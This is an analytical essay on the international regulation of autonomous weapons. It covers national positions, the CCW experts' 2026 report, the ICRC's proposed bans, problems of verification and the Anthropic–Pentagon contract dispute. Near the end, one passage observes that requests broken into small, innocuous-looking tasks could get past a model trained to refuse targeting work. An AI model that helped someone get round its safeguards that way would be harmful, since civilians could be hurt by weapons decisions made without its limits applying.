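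The directive bans no type of weapon and doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch, so a munition that searches a forest for missile launchers could comply. Guns that defend a ship or base under an operator's supervision are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an urgent case. *Controlling Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, accurately summarises the policy as keeping autonomous systems under human authority and within legal and ethical bounds, but almost any chain of command would fit that description.

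The directive's central phrase seems to have remained in place through 2026. *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP report published by Gulf News that November, still gives "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American position. But the directive is a departmental order, not a statute, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

France says it bans lethal autonomous weapons, but it permits "partially autonomous" ones. A French admiral told AFP that a commander always keeps "appropriate control", and that what this involves depends on the system and the situation. The French and American policies are closer than they sound, since both depend on what a commander considers appropriate.

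The wording of British policy has loosened over time. In 2013 ministers promised that weapons would always be under human control. In a 2022 policy paper, Britain opposed weapons that work without "context-appropriate human involvement", and involvement can mean much less than choosing the target. At the Geneva talks that ended in September 2026, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations (2026), the British delegate called human mechanisms of control only one part of a broader set of controls. She said human judgement in applying the law was what mattered. Under that view, Britain could still let software choose the individual target, provided that people had judged the likely effects beforehand.

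Britain has been just as careful about a treaty. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that a defence minister was asked in 2024 whether the government supported one and replied that it was working "constructively and proactively" within the existing talks.

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of them: they are lethal, they work without human intervention at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would be narrow, because adding an off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon. In September 2026, China told a preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules by consensus within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons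 (CCW).

Russia opposes new restrictions, wants each state to choose its own methods of control, and wants the talks to stay in the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript of the same meeting, its delegate said that discussing the weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive and that he hoped the experts' group would "remain a forum for discussions". Every state in that forum can block a decision, so Russia gives up little by staying in it.

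### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group of governmental experts that meets under the CCW had three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States could then turn the elements into a treaty or a declaration, or do nothing with them. The experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026 but actually in the early hours of the 5th, because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

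The report characterises an autonomous weapon by what it can do. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Hours before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group understood the words "is capable of" in the final wording to apply to the whole paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. The Turkish Kargu-2 can attack with or without an operator, so on this reading it would count as an autonomous weapon even if its maker sold it mainly as a piloted drone.

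In den Bosch also explained a phrase about a "specific group of targets", which excludes some systems from the characterisation. It refers to a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If an officer sees four launchers in a forest clearing and sends munitions to those four, she is not using an autonomous weapon in this sense. If she sends a munition to look for launchers in general, she is, even if the forest contains only four. This sensibly draws the line at whether a person or the software chose what gets hit.

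### Why "control" moved to the front

Many states wanted the text to require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States consistently opposed this and similar fixed formulas, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. The draft that reached the final session had "human judgement and control". The chair then proposed "control and human judgement", and that order stayed in the report.

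Delegates spent hours on this seemingly trivial change. Israel argued that reading "human judgement and control" as one concept suggests that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It said people can also exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to switch the weapon on. Singapore similarly argued that in air defence, a missile may arrive within seconds, leaving no time for anyone to intervene usefully.

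Pakistan objected that control is as human as judgement, because people set the area, the duration and the target profile. If the text attaches "human" only to judgement, someone could read it to mean that a machine may control itself. Norway called the new word order a major concession but was more worried about a draft sentence that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the attack will be lawful. An army might take this to mean that a decision before launch is always enough.

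Suppose a commander checks that a forest is empty and launches a munition that will stay in the air for an hour. Twenty minutes later, a column of refugees enters the trees. The sentence that Norway disliked would let her say that she had already made her determination. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on a new judgement when circumstances change, and said this follows from the existing duty to take constant care. It said this does not require watching the weapon every second. Its delegate said that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

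The ICRC took a position between these camps. It agreed that the law of war doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack. This is a good answer to Singapore's point. A crew can control the effects of a ship's gun without approving each shot, because they can predict what it will do over open sea for twenty minutes. The commander described above can't predict what a weapon will do in a forest with a road through it, and so can't control its effects in this way.

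### What the experts took out

Human Rights Watch says the final text no longer refers to the weapons' design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on the changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

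The chair removed a former paragraph 34, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing among other things, because of a problem with the word "shall". On 3 September he told delegates that some of them rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have (United Nations, 2026). He left the subject for possible negotiations.

Human Rights Watch also says that the text now covers only international humanitarian law rather than all international law. That seems slightly too pessimistic. When in den Bosch presented the adopted report a few days later, he described its standard as the "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Norway had understood a similar American proposal to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

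Losing "predictability" and "reliability" probably matters more. Before the session, the ICRC had called them essential because an army can't limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour it can't predict. In den Bosch said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But an officer might meet that requirement by knowing that a munition mistakes one bus in fifty for a launcher. A reliability requirement would also have meant deciding whether that error rate is acceptable.

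Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, told the meeting that it reads "must" in the report as restating duties that each state already has. Türkiye has not joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It does not accept that the report's references to control and human judgement create a new legal standard or require constant direct control, or that the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

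According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the report does little more than repeat existing law. Its description of an autonomous weapon is still useful, because states had argued for years about what counts as one and can't negotiate limits on something they define differently.

### Two more years

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead agreed to two more years of work, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and a group of experts will now develop an instrument and recommend its legal form.

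That form could still be a binding protocol. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to one "is still open". She called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts' task has advanced from listing elements to writing an instrument, but the states that disagree about its legal force have put off that argument until 2028.

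In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that specifically supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 belong to the CCW, a majority (55 per cent) of its 128 members. The gap between 163 and 76 suggests that many governments are willing to vote for talks without committing themselves to a treaty.

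A majority of states can't create binding rules in either the General Assembly, where resolutions of this kind are recommendations, or the CCW, where a single state can block a decision. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported in September that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The United States wanted flexibility even in the non-binding text.

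A majority of states could write their own treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China, which are among the countries most able to build autonomous weapons, joined neither treaty. The landmine treaty still made landmines disreputable and much less common. But five of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that countries expecting an attack might also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons.

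### Whether existing law is enough

Israel told the experts that the law of war already applies in full to autonomous weapons and is sufficient to govern them. A commander may not attack civilians, whatever weapon she uses, and a weapon that nobody can aim at a lawful target is already illegal. The first Additional Protocol also requires states to check the legality of every new weapon. A detailed rule written in 2026 may not suit the weapons of 2036, and could forbid a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians.

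Existing law already makes it illegal to send a drone at a school bus, but it is much less clear about what an army must do before launch. It sets no testing standard and doesn't settle how large an area or how long a search can still count as one attack. Two governments can therefore promise to obey the same rule and set very different limits. Austria wants a treaty partly to avoid such a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

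A treaty could be equally vague, however. The ICRC pointed out that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration, and Canada and Israel said armies would not have to apply all of them. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the chair to restore an explicit limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make before somebody authorises more. Such a limit would add to existing law, because an outsider could check it by counting the attacks.

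### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For all others, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers draft wording for the ban on targeting people, which would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose stored target description represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects these weapons to spread from armies to police forces and armed groups. Police could hardly use them lawfully, because human rights law allows lethal force only as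 a last resort.

The only objects that autonomous weapons could attack would be "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects can quickly become or stop being lawful targets as their use, location or purpose changes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so a stored description of one goes out of date much more slowly.

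At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, the drone's software was reportedly meant to choose an aim point such as a propane tank, which is not a military object by nature. This rule would have made it unlawful to leave that choice to the drone, even if the army had some reason to think the station was supplying troops. The rule would also prevent armies from using autonomous weapons against fighters who mount a machine gun on an ordinary pickup, or against a bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross. Armies would have to attack such targets with weapons that a person aims.

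The ban on targeting people seems well founded, because software can't yet reliably recognise surrender from camera images. This reason doesn't depend on the disputed argument about dignity. It would weaken if the software became reliable, but the worry about police and armed groups would remain.

### Checking what the software does

Any such rule needs a way to check whether states are obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but two physically identical drones may have different targeting instructions, and an army can change those instructions with a software update after the inspectors leave. Defining the weapon by what it can do avoids arguments about how an army has set it on a given day. That definition also covers a great many drones, since one with a camera and a small computer may need only a software update to choose its own targets.

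States could in theory open their software to each other. Türkiye has already ruled out any duty to share source code, and other governments would probably do the same, because an enemy who had the code could work out how to fool the weapon. Inspectors would also learn less from the code than they might hope, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on millions of trained numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how the network will label a farmer with a spade.

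Inspectors would therefore have to test the weapon, and tests need large samples. If software attacks a wrong target with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, inspectors need about 3,000 trials without an error. If they ran only 300 trials without an error, they could conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. The result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and inspectors would have to start again after each update.

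Compliance is easier to check after an attack. A treaty could require each weapon to record its software version, its target list and the images that led it to strike, in a form that the army can't alter unnoticed. Investigators could then compare the record with the wreckage. Ukrainian experts have already examined Russian drones without anyone's permission and found unencrypted code in them. A government determined to cheat would leave the recorder out. Still, states ban plenty of conduct in war that inspectors can't prevent, such as shooting prisoners, and these bans can still be useful even though nobody can verify compliance in advance.

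### Software that only advises

The September text covers systems that can select and attack a target on their own, so it does not cover software that only nominates targets, as long as a person approves the strike. The table applies the chair's reading of the text, and the ICRC's proposal, to some uses of software in the kill chain.

| Use | An autonomous weapon under the 2026 text? | Under the ICRC's proposal |
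|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Yes | Allowed, within limits |
| Munition that searches for missile launchers | Yes | Allowed, within limits |
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Yes | Banned |
| Drone that looks for a propane tank at a petrol station | Yes | Not allowed |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked | No | Not covered |
| Program that scores people, with 20 seconds to approve each name | No | Not covered |

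The text therefore covers the ship's gun but not the scoring program, even though the program leaves people with much less real control than the gun does. It also would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab, because a commander approved the target. The general law of war applied to that strike, as it does to every strike, but the new text has no rules on how target lists are made.

Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda in Geneva was "very narrow" and left out target generation. In the same AFP report, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons could make this problem worse. An army could avoid the limits on drones that search for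 targets by adding an approval button, giving the operator three seconds to decide, and classifying the system as decision support.

The narrow scope is defensible because decision-support software includes maps, translation programs and spreadsheets, and a treaty that tried to regulate all of it would probably never be finished. States could instead regulate the approval of each target by requiring a minimum of evidence and time, however the target was nominated. Few such rules exist. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not binding. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

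### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Software suppliers can set limits where states haven't. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy required officials to write "any lawful use" into such contracts, and Defence Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept that term.

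Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

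The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. By their own accounts, the two sides disagreed less about the military's immediate plans than about who could rule out these uses.

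After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order based on another statute. Its judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. Neither ruling was final.

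There is a serious democratic objection to Anthropic's position, which is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might find in the middle of a campaign that the mapping, translation and targeting software all came with different rules. A company also knows less than the army about the threat the army faces.

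The objection would be very strong if a company claimed the right to approve operations one by one. It is weaker against a limit that both sides know before they sign, because the government can buy from someone else. Armies should also want suppliers to tell them when a product isn't reliable enough for a certain use. If an army ignores the warning, it is clear who took the risk, as with the weight limit on a bridge. Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to defend in this way, since it concerns what the government ought to do and not only what the software can do.

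In practice, a supplier's limits may do little to restrain a military. The supplier may be unable to see how the military uses its model on a classified network. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, but if the model receives one small task at a time, such as comparing two photographs, the requests may contain no sign that they are part of choosing a target. A rival can also take the contract, as happened in Project Maven after Google withdrew. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

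OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out directing autonomous weapons. The clause it published forbids this wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, the clause may forbid much less than it seems. What the clause forbids would also change if a defence secretary rewrote the directive.
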